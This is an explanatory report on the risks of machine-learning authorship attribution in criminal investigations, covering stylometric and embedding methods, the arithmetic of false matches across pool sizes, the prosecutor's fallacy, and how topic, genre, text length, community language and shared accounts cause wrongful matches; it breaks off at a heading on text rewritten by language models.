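# Wrongful accusation, privacy and bias risks of machine-learning authorship attribution in criminal investigations

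## How authorship attribution works and where investigators use it

Authorship attribution uses the language of a text to estimate which of several people wrote it. It doesn't include handwriting analysis, which a practitioner at Forensic Linguistics Intelligence calls a completely different discipline. Literary scholars have long used attribution to settle who wrote disputed plays and essays. Police and prosecutors use it on threats, ransom notes, claims of responsibility and anonymous online accounts. Some analysts read the texts closely, while others use stylometry, which measures writing style by counting features such as function words ("of", "the", "but") or short runs of characters. Many stylometric systems now rely on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples which features distinguish one writer from another.

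Mikros (2025) writes in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that all of this work rests on two assumptions. The first is that each person has a distinctive way of using language, which linguists call an idiolect. The second is that its features recur steadily enough across that person's texts to allow comparison. McKinnon, a programme manager in US intelligence research, told Defense One (2022) that if you asked 100 people to describe in a sentence or two how to open a door, you would probably get about 100 different answers. This example makes the first assumption plausible but doesn't support the second, since the same person might describe it differently next week.

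The forensic linguist Tim Grant thinks the first assumption often claims more than a case needs. If only five people could have written a letter, their writing only has to differ from one another's. Grant (2022) calls this pairwise distinctiveness in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*. A search through the whole internet needs the far stronger claim that each person's writing differs from everyone else's.

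### From an email to a ranked list

Suppose a warehouse manager receives an anonymous 200-word email threatening to burn the building down. This email is the questioned text. Police believe one of five employees sent it, and those five are the candidate pool. Investigators begin by collecting known writing, which is text that everyone accepts a particular employee wrote, such as shift reports and messages to colleagues.

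The comparison is already difficult because people write shift reports and threats differently, and 200 words is very little text. Grant cites work by Grieve and colleagues suggesting that standard methods perform poorly below 500 words. Grant also cites German federal police figures for criminal texts from 2002 to 2005, which averaged 248 words and were mostly under 200. The analyst also needs some reason to think that one person wrote the whole email. Grant finds that assumption reasonable for a sexually explicit message but less so for a letter extorting money from a company, which several people may have drafted.

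The next step is to turn each text into numbers, which one family of methods does by counting features. The most famous success of these methods is with the Federalist Papers, 85 newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 in favour of the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed twelve of them. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared the use of 30 function words across the essays and attributed the twelve to Madison, as nearly all historians do on other grounds. Juola (2008) explains in *Authorship Attribution* that function words suit the task because they depend little on topic, whereas two accounts of the same football match will share words like "score" and "winner" whoever wrote them.

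A standard way to compare such counts is Burrows' Delta. For each word, the analyst calculates how far a text's rate of use lies above or below the average, in standard deviations (a measure of how much writers usually vary). Delta is the average gap between two texts on that scale, so a small Delta means similar habits. Here are invented rates per 1,000 words for the email and two of the employees, Avery and Blake:

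| Word | Average writer | Standard deviation | Email | Avery | Blake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 10 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| but | 6 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| of | 25 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The email's rate for "the" is one standard deviation below average and Avery's is half a standard deviation below, a gap of 0.5. The gaps for "but" and "of" are 0.5 and 0, which gives Avery a Delta of 0.33. Blake's gaps are 2, 2.5 and 2, for a Delta of 2.17, so Avery looks much closer. But the email has only 200 words, so its rate of 10 per 1,000 for "but" comes from two occurrences. If the sender had used the word once, Avery's Delta would have risen to 0.83 and Blake's would have fallen to 1.33. Real analyses compare many more than three words, which makes the result more stable, but the email would still be a small sample.

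Analysts also count n-grams, sequences of n neighbouring words or characters. The phrase "burn it" contains five character 3-grams, counting the space: "bur", "urn", "rn ", "n i" and " it". Character n-grams capture spelling, word endings and punctuation together, and they work well. But many of them mean nothing to a linguist, which Grant regards as a real problem in court, where an expert should be able to explain what one writer does that another doesn't. Whichever features they count, analysts can use a classifier instead of simple averaging. A classifier is a program that calculates how much weight to give each feature from labelled samples of each employee's writing, then assigns the email to the employee whose pattern fits best.

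The other family of methods replaces hand-picked features with a neural network, which converts each text into a style embedding, a list of numbers that represents the writer's style as a point in space. Training adjusts the network until texts by the same author land close together and texts by different authors far apart. The University of Southern California's system SADIRI works from hundreds of thousands of examples and is designed to capture style, such as the use of commas or bullet points, rather than topic, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school.

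Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the comparison. Suppose the network places the email at (0.6, 0.8), Avery at (0.8, 0.6) and Blake at (1, 0). Systems usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths (all 1 here). Avery scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and Blake scores 0.60. The system scores the other three employees the same way and ranks all five, with Avery at the top.

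The 0.96 is a similarity score, not a 96 per cent chance that Avery wrote the email. To use it as evidence, an analyst needs something like a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if Avery wrote the email than if someone else did.

The score also comes without reasons. An analyst can point to the two uses of "but", whereas the coordinates of an embedding correspond to nothing a reader would recognise. Researchers are trying to make such models explainable. In the user study for *XAM* (2025), a tool built for this purpose, participants saw a text by a mystery author, three candidates, the model's choice and an explanation of it, then judged whether the choice was correct. To produce the baseline explanations, the researchers grouped the training authors into clusters and asked a second model, a large language model, to describe how each cluster writes.

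Large language models can also attribute texts directly. Mikros reports an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2024) in which Llama 3, an open model from Meta, picked the right author of film-site texts and blogs from ten candidates about 85 per cent of the time.

### What the system is being asked

Avery would head that list even if none of the five employees had sent the email, because some name always comes first. This is why it matters whether the candidate set is closed or open. In a closed set, the true author is certainly among the candidates, as with the Federalist Papers, where the choice was between Hamilton and Madison. In an open set, the true author may not be among them, so the right answer may be "none of these". Juola calls the open version much harder.

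In a criminal case, the police decide who is in the pool of possible authors, and Grant holds that they are therefore responsible for the evidence that the pool is complete. The linguist can then give a conditional opinion, for example that the evidence is strongest for Avery among these five people. The condition can easily be left out when the laboratory's opinion is passed on to the investigating officer.

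Authorship verification tests whether one particular person wrote a text. There are no other candidates to compare, so the conclusion depends on how similar the texts must be to count as the same person's work, and Grant thinks no principled threshold exists. He considers the hardest case to be comparing one questioned text with one known text, because a single sample has to represent everything the person writes. Author profiling infers traits such as age or native language from a text, without comparing individuals.

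Grant uses the term "author search" for the other extreme, where the pool contains 100,000 people or more. Kredens and colleagues tested this kind of search on internet forums. Given a single post and a collection of 114,000 authors, their method put the true author among the first thirty results 47.9 per cent of the time. With fifty posts, the rate rose to 89.7 per cent. When the collection grew to 588,000 authors, the rates dropped to 19.2 per cent for one post and 45.1 per cent for fifty.

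### Leads, warrants and trials

Whether results like these are good enough depends on what the police do with them. ExpertFile's *How authorship language helped catch a domestic terrorist* notes that different types of language analysis can help at different stages of an investigation, as in the Karvounakis case.

The least demanding use is narrowing a search, where a result only has to be worth checking. Chiang's *How Criminals Give Themselves Away with their Language* describes how Australian police found Shannon McCoole, who ran a child abuse forum on the dark web. An officer noticed that the forum's anonymous administrator often greeted people with "hiyas". Investigators searched ordinary websites about the administrator's known interests and found the same greeting, under similar usernames, on a four-wheel-drive forum and a basketball forum. The greeting alone would have been very weak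 proof, but it was an excellent lead because the police could test it against other facts. A thirty-name list from an author search is also a lead, but at least twenty-nine of the people on it did not write the text. In the single-post experiment with 114,000 authors, more than half of the lists did not include the real author.

A search warrant requires more evidence. In the United States the standard is probable cause, roughly a reasonable ground to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The leading example of language evidence meeting this standard is the case of the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995. After newspapers published his manifesto, relatives of Theodore Kaczynski recognised its ideas and style and handed over his letters. According to Grant, the FBI agent Jim Fitzgerald listed more than six hundred comparisons between the letters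 and the bomber's writings, some of them near-identical sentences, others only "somewhat similar". Fitzgerald claimed no expertise in linguistics at the time. The linguist Robin Lakoff argued for the defence that the parallels did not amount to probable cause. The court disagreed and upheld the search, which had uncovered bomb-making materials in Kaczynski's cabin. The case against him rested on what the search found, and the language evidence was needed only to justify the search.

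At trial, no later search can correct a mistake. The standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt applies to the prosecution's case as a whole, but a jury may give an expert's opinion on authorship great weight. English courts have accepted such opinions. Grant reports that in *R v Hodgson* (2009), the linguist Malcolm Coulthard's evidence about text messages survived an appeal. In most jurisdictions, investigators use profiles only as intelligence, not as evidence in court.

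### Who uses it, and how much of it is machine learning

None of those three cases depended on machine learning. People compared the texts by eye or with modest help from a computer, as they have in most of the criminal casework on record.

Few police forces employ their own specialists. According to Grant, only the German federal police keep a linguistics unit inside their official forensic science division. Elsewhere, investigators call in academics. Britain's National Crime Agency asked Grant and Jack Grieve to profile an anonymous blackmailer, later identified as Matthew Falder. According to Chiang, the two worked from unusual phrases and vocabulary. Some of these academics also write software. The University of Manchester's *Forensic Language Analysis Lab* lists a 2026 package called "idiolect" for forensic authorship analysis.

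Private firms have brought computational authorship attribution closest to a criminal charge. French investigators hired the Swiss company OrphAnalytics to examine anonymous letters in the case of Grégory Villemin, a four-year-old murdered in 1984. Its 2020 report pointed to the boy's great-aunt. The Dial's *Can a Comma Solve a Crime?* (2024) calls this the first use of stylometry in a major French criminal investigation; lawyers for the great-aunt and her husband had already dismissed an earlier analysis as "pseudo expertise". The company's head describes algorithms that look for patterns in syntax much as one would in DNA. This is stylometry by computer, but not necessarily machine learning. RTL's *Affaire Grégory* (2026) reported that a court in Dijon ruled in July 2026 that too much time had passed to pursue the accusations against her, so no trial has tested OrphAnalytics's report. A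 clearer example of machine learning comes from journalism. For a *New York Times* investigation, OrphAnalytics and a French academic team separately analysed social media posts and named the same two men as the likely authors behind the QAnon conspiracy theory.

The largest documented investment comes from US intelligence. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022) announced HIATUS, which McKinnon managed. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, gave the work to six lead contractors. One of them, Charles River Analytics, has Grant's former institute at Aston University on its team. IARPA's *Intelligence Summary* scheduled the programme to run for 45 months from late 2022, which puts its end in mid-2026. Rival teams built systems to match texts by the same author in large collections, and other systems to defeat the matching.

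The test documents were similar in length to those in police work. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) describes one HIATUS test set with texts in five genres and a median of 206 words per document, close to the German police figures. However, the texts to identify came from people writing specially for the programme, who had less reason to disguise their style than someone making a threat.

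Several US federal agencies have already received HIATUS tools, according to GSA's *Experiments*, a government page that offers the tools free to federal agencies and lists human trafficking and online fraud among the problems they should help with. The page names neither the agencies nor any case. The Justice Department's public lists of its AI systems are too incomplete to show whether its investigators use the tools. The department withheld some information from DOJ's *AI Inventory* (2025) as sensitive to law enforcement, and it acknowledged that the next list, with 315 entries, was also incomplete, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Investigators could regularly use an attribution tool to generate leads without it appearing on either list.

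Courtroom use of authorship attribution is easier to observe, and specialists are cautious about it. In *Computational Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Argamon (2018) judged computational methods reliable enough for real cases but no substitute for expertise and careful human judgment. Sheila Queralt, a forensic linguist in Barcelona, told The Dial that courts cannot rely on computation alone and that an expert must always be there to explain the findings.

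## From a similarity score to a suspect: the arithmetic of false matches

An attribution system can be right about almost everyone it examines even though most of the people it flags are innocent. When it examines many people, even a small error rate produces more false matches than there are authors to find.

Suppose the police in the warehouse case use a system that flags anyone whose known writing is close enough to the threatening email, rather than ranking the employees. In tests, it flags 95 per cent of true authors and 1 per cent of other people. If it flags Avery, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, meaning the flag is 95 times as probable if Avery wrote the email as if someone else did.

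The top of the fraction measures how similar the texts are, and the bottom measures how typical that similarity is of other writers (*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, 2026). Investigators can easily neglect the bottom. If half the warehouse staff use "but" as often as Avery does, finding the same habit in the email is very weak evidence that Avery wrote it. Grant calls a match on features that many people share "relatively meaningless".

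The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability that Avery is the author. That probability also depends on how likely Avery was to be the author before the flag. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before considering the language evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), the judge or jury in a trial forms the prior odds from the evidence they have already heard.

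### Ten writers or a thousand

If ten people could have written the email and all are equally likely, the prior odds that Avery wrote it are 1 to 9. The flag multiplies these odds by 95, giving 95 to 9, or a probability of about 91 per cent. If 1,000 equally likely people could have written it, the odds after the flag are 95 to 999, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

Counting the people flagged makes the second figure less surprising. Of the 1,000 people, the system will almost certainly flag the one who wrote the email, and it will also flag about ten of the other 999. Avery is one of about eleven flagged people, only one of whom wrote the email.

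The table extends the calculation to other pool sizes. The largest is taken from a pool of Reddit users in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025), but the error rates are still the invented ones.

| People in the pool | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the author | Chance of at least one flag if the author is not in the pool |
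|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 49% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% | almost 100% |
| 111,396 | 1,114 | 0.09% | almost 100% |

A flag among 1,000 people would be as likely to be correct as one among ten only if the system flagged about one innocent person in 11,000, instead of one in 100.

These percentages apply to a flagged person when nobody knows the other results. If the system checked all ten employees and flagged only Avery, the probability that Avery sent the email rises above 99 per cent, because the system has nearly ruled out the others. If it flagged Blake too, the probability for each of them is just under 50 per cent. Both figures assume that one of the ten sent the email.

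### When the author is not in the pool

Suppose now that none of the ten wrote the text. Each has a 99 per cent chance of not being flagged, so the chance that none is flagged is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The system therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of flagging at least one innocent person. With 1,000 innocent people, it is almost certain to flag someone and will flag ten on average. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the general formula for the chance of at least one false flag as 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the rate of false flags and n is the number of innocent people. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but if several colleagues write alike, false flags will tend to cluster.

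The police usually don't know whether the author is in the pool. If they think there is an even chance that one of the ten employees sent the email, Avery's prior probability is 5 per cent, not 10. A flag then raises it to 83 per cent instead of 91.

If a system must always name somebody and the true author is not among its candidates, it will always produce a false match. In one test, *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) removed the true author from the training data, which forced the classifier to assign the text to somebody else. Tests can allow for this problem, as *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) does by placing half of its 200 test authors outside the known pool.

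If one person wrote the text, a shortlist of eight contains at least seven innocent people, and all eight are innocent if the author is not on it. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the list includes the author, the average probability for each person is 10 per cent. The probability for the top-ranked person may be higher than that, but only testing can establish how much higher.

A longer list is more likely to include the author, but it is weaker evidence against each person on it. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026), lists of 20 people included the author 78.1 per cent of the time, and lists of 100 did so 93.1 per cent of the time. On average, each person listed therefore had a 3.9 per cent chance of being the author on the shorter lists and a 0.9 per cent chance on the longer ones.

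### What a classifier's percentage means

Some systems display a percentage for each candidate, but this doesn't remove the need for the arithmetic above. A classifier might give Avery 92 per cent, Blake 5 per cent and the other three employees 1 per cent each. It divides the full 100 per cent among these five people, with no option for "none of these", so it could give Avery 92 per cent even if a stranger sent the email. The percentage is the classifier's confidence, which may differ greatly from how often the classifier is right.

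Calibration makes such numbers match reality. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain it with weather forecasts. If it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, the forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on only 60 per cent, the forecaster is overestimating.

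An analyst can run the authorship system on many pairs of texts whose authors are known. Avery's similarity score was 0.96. Suppose scores close to 0.96 turn up in 300 of 10,000 pairs by the same author and in 30 of 10,000 pairs by different authors. The likelihood ratio for that score is then 10. If one of the five employees certainly sent the email and all were equally likely beforehand, the odds that Avery sent it are 10 to 4, a probability of 71 per cent. In practice, analysts usually fit a curve to the scores using logistic regression instead of counting pairs at each score. Barlow and colleagues write that every existing verification method needs separate calibration before its scores can serve as likelihood ratios, although they propose a way to avoid that step for one method.

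A probability that is well calibrated in one setting can mislead in another. Imagine a verification program tested on a collection in which half the pairs of texts have the same author. When it gives a probability of 95 per cent, it is right 95 per cent of the time. Because the prior odds are even, 95 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. In a search of 1,000 equally likely writers, the same result gives odds of 19 to 999, a probability of less than 2 per cent. A likelihood ratio is safer to report because the prior odds can then be set for each case.

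Much stylometry still lacks this step. The 2024 review *Stylometry and forensic science*, by Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues, found that a coherent probabilistic way to assess the value of stylometric results was "largely absent". One co-author works at OrphAnalytics, the company that analysed the letters in the Grégory Villemin case.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

A prosecutor might tell the jury that the system flags only 1 per cent of innocent people, so there is a 99 per cent chance that Avery wrote the email. This argument, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of a flag if Avery is innocent (1 per cent) with the probability that Avery is innocent given the flag (about 91 per cent in the pool of 1,000). *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes the same error in terms of likelihood ratios, where assuming even prior odds turns a ratio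 of 95 into odds of 95 to 1.

Courts know the fallacy mainly from DNA cases. At trial in the English case of Deen, the one-in-three-million chance of seeing the DNA evidence if the defendant was innocent was presented as the chance that he was innocent. Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* reports that the appeal court found this unfair to Deen, and that courts later overturned other convictions based mainly on DNA.

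In the American case *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010, reproduced by FindLaw), the match probability was also one in three million, and the prosecutor told jurors they could be "99.999967 percent sure". The state admitted the fallacy, but the Supreme Court still ruled against Brown because the DNA remained powerful evidence and other evidence also pointed to him. A likelihood ratio in the millions can be high enough for a conclusion to hold despite this kind of mistake, but a ratio of 95 is too low.

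Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake. Mathematics Today's *Lies Damned Lies and Expert Witnesses* (1996) gives the example of a blood type found in 1 per cent of people, which about 8,000 residents of a city of 800,000 would share. The defence might conclude that the chance of guilt is 1 in 8,000. That is correct only if nothing else distinguishes the defendant from the other residents, and even then the blood match has made guilt about a hundred times more likely. Likewise, the flag on Avery still has value even though ten other people may have one, because it raises the probability from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent.

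Extremely small probabilities can also be miscalculated. If an analyst finds 15 unusual habits in both the email and Avery's writing, multiplying their frequencies can understate the chance of a coincidental match. The multiplication assumes that the habits were chosen in advance, which they were not if the analyst read the two sets of texts looking for anything they shared. Pollanen gives an example from surveillance in which each of 1,000 attributes has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching an innocent person. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the chance of matching any 15 or more of the 1,000 is about 1 in 4,400, so a city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 matches. Writing habits also tend to occur together. Someone who leaves the apostrophe out of "don't" probably leaves it out of "can't" as well, so multiplying the two frequencies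 counts one habit twice.

To avoid these errors, Cuellar wants experts to report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. European forensic institutes translate the ratios into words, and a ratio of 95 counts as "moderate" support. That wording is the same whether the probability that the suspect wrote the text is 9 per cent or 91, so jurors still need to know how many other people could have written it. They may also misread the ratio. Grant cites experiments in which mock jurors changed their minds less than the ratios implied, and sometimes took weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

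### Counting the same resemblance twice

Suppose nobody suspected Avery until the police ran the system on the writing of 1,000 employees and it flagged Avery. The probability that Avery was the author was then 9 per cent. The prosecution hires an expert, who compares the same texts and also reports a likelihood ratio of 95. This second comparison adds no new evidence, but if jurors treat the search and the report as separate reasons to suspect Avery, they will multiply the odds by 95 twice and arrive at a probability of about 90 per cent.

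The error is harder to notice if the court hears only about the expert's comparison. Jurors may assume that the police already had reasons to suspect Avery, and start from odds like 1 to 9 when the right odds were 1 to 999. Fresh samples of Avery's writing might reveal that the original samples were unusual, but if Avery happens to write like the sender, the fresh samples will probably resemble the sender's writing too.

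Statisticians have argued for more than two decades about a similar problem with DNA databases. As Pollanen describes the dispute, Stockmarr held that searching a database makes coincidental matches more likely, whereas Balding held that the likelihood ratio is the same however the police found the suspect. Pollanen multiplies the false match rate by the number of people searched. For a full DNA profile and a million people, that gives about one false match in a million searches, so the search makes little difference. For the 1,000 employees, it gives ten false matches in a single search. Balding's point still applies to Avery, whose likelihood ratio is 95 with or without the search, but the prior odds have to reflect everyone who could have written the email.

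The FBI made a serious fingerprint error after a search of this kind. Following the Madrid train bombings of 2004, it searched its database for a print from a bag of detonators. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the computer ranked the print of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, fourth on a list of 20, and the FBI wrongly identified him as the source. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, show that an expert for the defence agreed with the FBI, although Spanish police matched the print to another man. The Inspector General warned that a database that large can produce a "confusingly similar" print, according to Forensic Resources' summary, *Inspector General's Report on the FBI Mayfield Error*. A search for the closest match also finds the innocent people who are hardest to distinguish from the true source.

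### When other evidence can make up for a weak match

One reply is that authorship is only one item of evidence among several. English courts treat DNA this way. In *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal said that the significance of a match depends critically on what else is known about the suspect. The Open University quotes a jury direction for a match probability of 1 in 20 million, in which the judge tells jurors that two or three other people in Britain probably match too, and that they must use the other evidence to decide whether the defendant is the right one.

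For authorship, the reply works when the other evidence is independent, meaning that an innocent person who writes like the sender is no more likely than other innocent people to have that evidence against them. Suppose a login record shows that only ten of the 1,000 employees, including Avery, could have used the computer that sent the email. The probability that Avery sent it rises from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. The result is the same whether the police check the record before or after running the system. The bomb-making materials in Theodore Kaczynski's cabin were also independent evidence, because writing like the Unabomber doesn't make an innocent person more likely to have such materials at home.

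The reply fails when the other evidence is already in the calculation. If the police chose the ten employees because of the login record, the prior odds of 1 to 9 already include it, and the prosecution can't use it to raise the 91 per cent further. A second program that measures similar features in the same texts adds much less than its own likelihood ratio suggests, and so does the opinion of a colleague who thinks the email sounds like Avery. A witness who knows about the flag may also remember things differently because of it.

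Evidence that the police look for only after the flag needs particular care. Suppose they investigate Avery and discover a grudge against the manager. If a third of the employees have a similar grudge, its likelihood ratio is at most 3. Together with the flag, it raises the probability that Avery is the author to only about 22 per cent in the pool of 1,000. About three of the ten innocent people whom the system would also flag probably have a grudge too, and the police would find it if they investigated them.

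## Why a model picks the wrong author

The warehouse example assumed that the system flags 1 per cent of innocent people, but how often a real system picks the wrong person depends on the texts it compares. Criminal cases often involve the kinds of text these systems handle worst.

### Topic mistaken for style

Suppose the threatening email complains about the broken heating, and Avery has complained about the heating to colleagues. A program that compares all the words in these texts will rate them as similar whoever wrote the email. Analysts count function words partly to avoid this, but topic affects those too. Someone describing a quarrel needs "he" and "she" more often than someone describing a delivery schedule. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) reports that Mikros and Argiri examined several features that are in theory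 independent of topic and found that many of them varied with it.

Neural networks have the same problem. Most people keep writing about the same few subjects, so a network trained to place an author's texts close together can often succeed by recognising the subject. A single network typically mixes style with content, as *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) notes, so some of the topic remains in the embedding. Embeddings can also pick up names and contact details. The developers of SADIRI's second version replaced these with placeholders before training, because the model could otherwise have used them to match authors without learning anything about style.

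Developers also try to remove the influence of topic through their choice of training texts. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen contrasted each text with one by a different person on a similar topic, for example from the same conversation, so that topic was less useful for telling the writers apart. The resulting embeddings depended less on content than earlier ones, according to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). SADIRI's developers used the two texts by each author that were least alike in topic.

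The test texts in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* include instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news report about an earthquake, both written by the same person. They also include a stranger's instructions for making a rug, which look much more like the tie-back instructions than the earthquake report does. Programs that compare only content placed a text by the right author among the first eight results in less than 1 per cent of searches.

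Correcting a model's reliance on subject matter can go too far. When the developers trained one component to distinguish an author's texts only from other people's texts on the same subject, it learned to treat a shared subject as a sign of different authors. The system's success rate on the longer texts fell from 42.1 to 34.8 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that careful training can make a model focus on style rather than topic. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compared SADIRI's embeddings with those of StyleDistance, a model trained to ignore content, and found an almost perfect correlation. The main differences SADIRI records therefore seem to be stylistic, though some smaller ones could still reflect topic.

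### A different kind of text

Suppose Blake sent the threatening email. The police have only shift reports from Blake, but they have a series of angry messages from Avery. The email may look more like Avery's writing simply because angry messages resemble one another.

Tim Grant had to compare texts from different genres when Scottish police suspected Nikolaos Karvounakis of planting a bomb in an Edinburgh park in 2018. To support a search warrant, he compared a blog post claiming responsibility with song lyrics and other short texts from the website of Karvounakis's band. He found some rare words and phrases in both, but warned that his certainty was low because the genres differed. *Impostors tending towards the wild* (Clarke and Grant, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with results from PAN, a series of competitions in which research teams test their software on the same texts. The best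 systems typically scored over 93 per cent when the texts being compared shared a genre, but barely better than chance when they didn't.

The 93 per cent is an average of five measures, not plain accuracy. The best systems in the 2021 competition averaged more than 0.93 on pairs of fan fiction stories. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022) describes the next competition, which paired essays, emails, text messages and business memos by students aged 18 to 22. It reports a measure called AUROC, the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random pair by one author than to a random pair by two authors. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best system reached 0.598.

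For an accused person, it matters whether a program tends to declare false matches or miss real ones. Of the 10,478 test pairs, 5,239 had the same author. A simple program that counts character sequences had the best combined score, but it declared 9,199 pairs to be matches, so at least 3,960 of its matches were false. One of the best systems from 2021 made the opposite mistake and found only ten matches. Its developers had tuned it on fan fiction, so it required far more similarity than can be expected between a text message and an essay by the same person.

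In 2023 the organisers of the PAN authorship verification task added speech. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023) reports a best AUROC of 0.616, and many systems did little better than guessing.

Newer systems do much better than that. On the HIATUS tests, where the two texts by the same author always differ in both genre and topic, SADIRI's second version searched texts by tens of thousands of people. Its first eight results included one by the right author in 48.3 per cent of searches with long documents and 68.4 per cent with medium-length ones. The figures for LUAR, a model from 2021, were 7.2 and 18.2 per cent on the same texts. But even though the pool always contained the right author, all eight of SADIRI's results were by other people in more than half of the searches with long documents.

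*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. It uses forum posts, reviews and stories from a German fan fiction site. It reports F1, which combines the share of a system's claimed matches that are right with the share of real matches it finds. A perfect score is 1, but a program that calls every pair a match gets 0.67 if half the pairs are matches. The best systems scored between 0.78 and 0.89 within a genre. Across genres, the best result was 0.77, for reviews against forum posts, and comparisons involving stories were harder. In English, the same approach raised the best score for matching news articles with tweets from 0.80 to 0.87. It worked best across genres after training on a mixture of them, so a system trained on only one kind of text is a poor choice for a case that involves two.

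Kiefer and colleagues also measured which habits survive a change of genre:

stability = 1 − (variation within an author across genres ÷ variation between authors)

A feature's stability compares how much it changes when a writer switches genre with how much it differs between writers. If a typical writer's comma rate changes by 2 per 100 words between genres, and writers differ from one another by 4, the stability of that feature is 0.5. Stability is negative when a feature varies more between genres than between writers. Overall, 80 per cent of the features had positive stability, but only 48 per cent did between reviews and stories. Which features were most stable also varied greatly from one pair of genres to another, so analysts cannot rely on a single list of stable features.

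Time has a similar effect. F1 fell from 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart to 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. If the police have only Blake's old letters, an email Blake wrote last week may look closer to someone else's writing.

### Short texts

Suppose the sender's long-run rate for "but" is the 10 per 1,000 seen in the email, or two uses in 200 words. If the uses fall at random, the count in a text of that length typically varies by about 1.4 either way (the square root of 2), which is 7 per 1,000. That is more than three times the standard deviation between writers in the example, which was 2 per 1,000. The sender would have to write about 2,500 words to bring the chance variation down to 2 per 1,000.

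Short texts are hard to attribute even for systems that combine many features. In the 2022 PAN competition, combined scores were lowest for comparisons between memos and text messages, the pairing with the shortest texts. One program that performed tolerably on longer texts practically failed on this pairing. By AUROC alone, however, the hardest pairing was essays and memos, so length was not the only difficulty.

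The German data separate the effects of length and genre better. Reviews and forum posts had almost the same average length, 184 and 173 words, yet reviews were much easier to match. Stories were also harder to match than reviews, even though they averaged 1,358 words. When Kiefer and colleagues made every text 500 words long, reviews were still the easiest. A long enough text can still be a poor sample of someone's style if its genre leaves little room for personal habits.

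### The language of a forum or a trade

People who spend time together adopt the same expressions. Suppose the email and Avery's messages both contain a phrase that one person in 1,000 uses in the general population. If Avery would be certain to use it in the email, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. But if half of the warehouse staff use the phrase, the ratio is only 2 when Avery is compared with them. An analyst who compares Avery with the general population therefore treats an expression common in the warehouse as if it were particular to Avery.

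Isobelle Clarke's later analysis in the Karvounakis case dealt with this problem. By then the police had blog posts that they believed they could show he had written. Clarke identified word sequences that recurred in those posts and looked for them in three other places: posts by other writers on the same eco-extremist blog, English written by other Greek speakers, since people with the same first language can share habits, and general collections of English. The sequences hardly occurred in any of them. A check against general English alone could not have distinguished Karvounakis from the rest of his movement.

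Few studies have directly measured how many false matches come from community language. The nearest evidence comes from *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026), which tested whether two models could tell authors apart within documents assembled from several people's writing. Of the five genres, both models did worst on instructions, which, like many professional documents, have a highly standardised format and technical vocabulary.

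### Accounts with more than one writer

Attribution systems often assume that each account has one author. If two people share an account, the "known writing" is a mixture. Suppose Avery uses "but" 9 times per 1,000 words and a colleague uses it 3 times. If each writes half the text, the account's rate is 6, the same as the average writer's in the example. The mixture resembles neither person's writing, and it will seem closer to many strangers' writing than either person's own texts would. An editor who corrects everyone's reports has a similar effect.

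The labels in research data can hide this problem. In *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, Saxena (2026) developed models to link advertisements by possible human traffickers. One dataset, from an escort site, used phone numbers as labels in place of the advertisers' identities. If several people write advertisements for one number, a correct match identifies the number but not the writer. That may be enough to map a network, but not to accuse someone of writing a particular advertisement.

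### Text that a language model has rewritten

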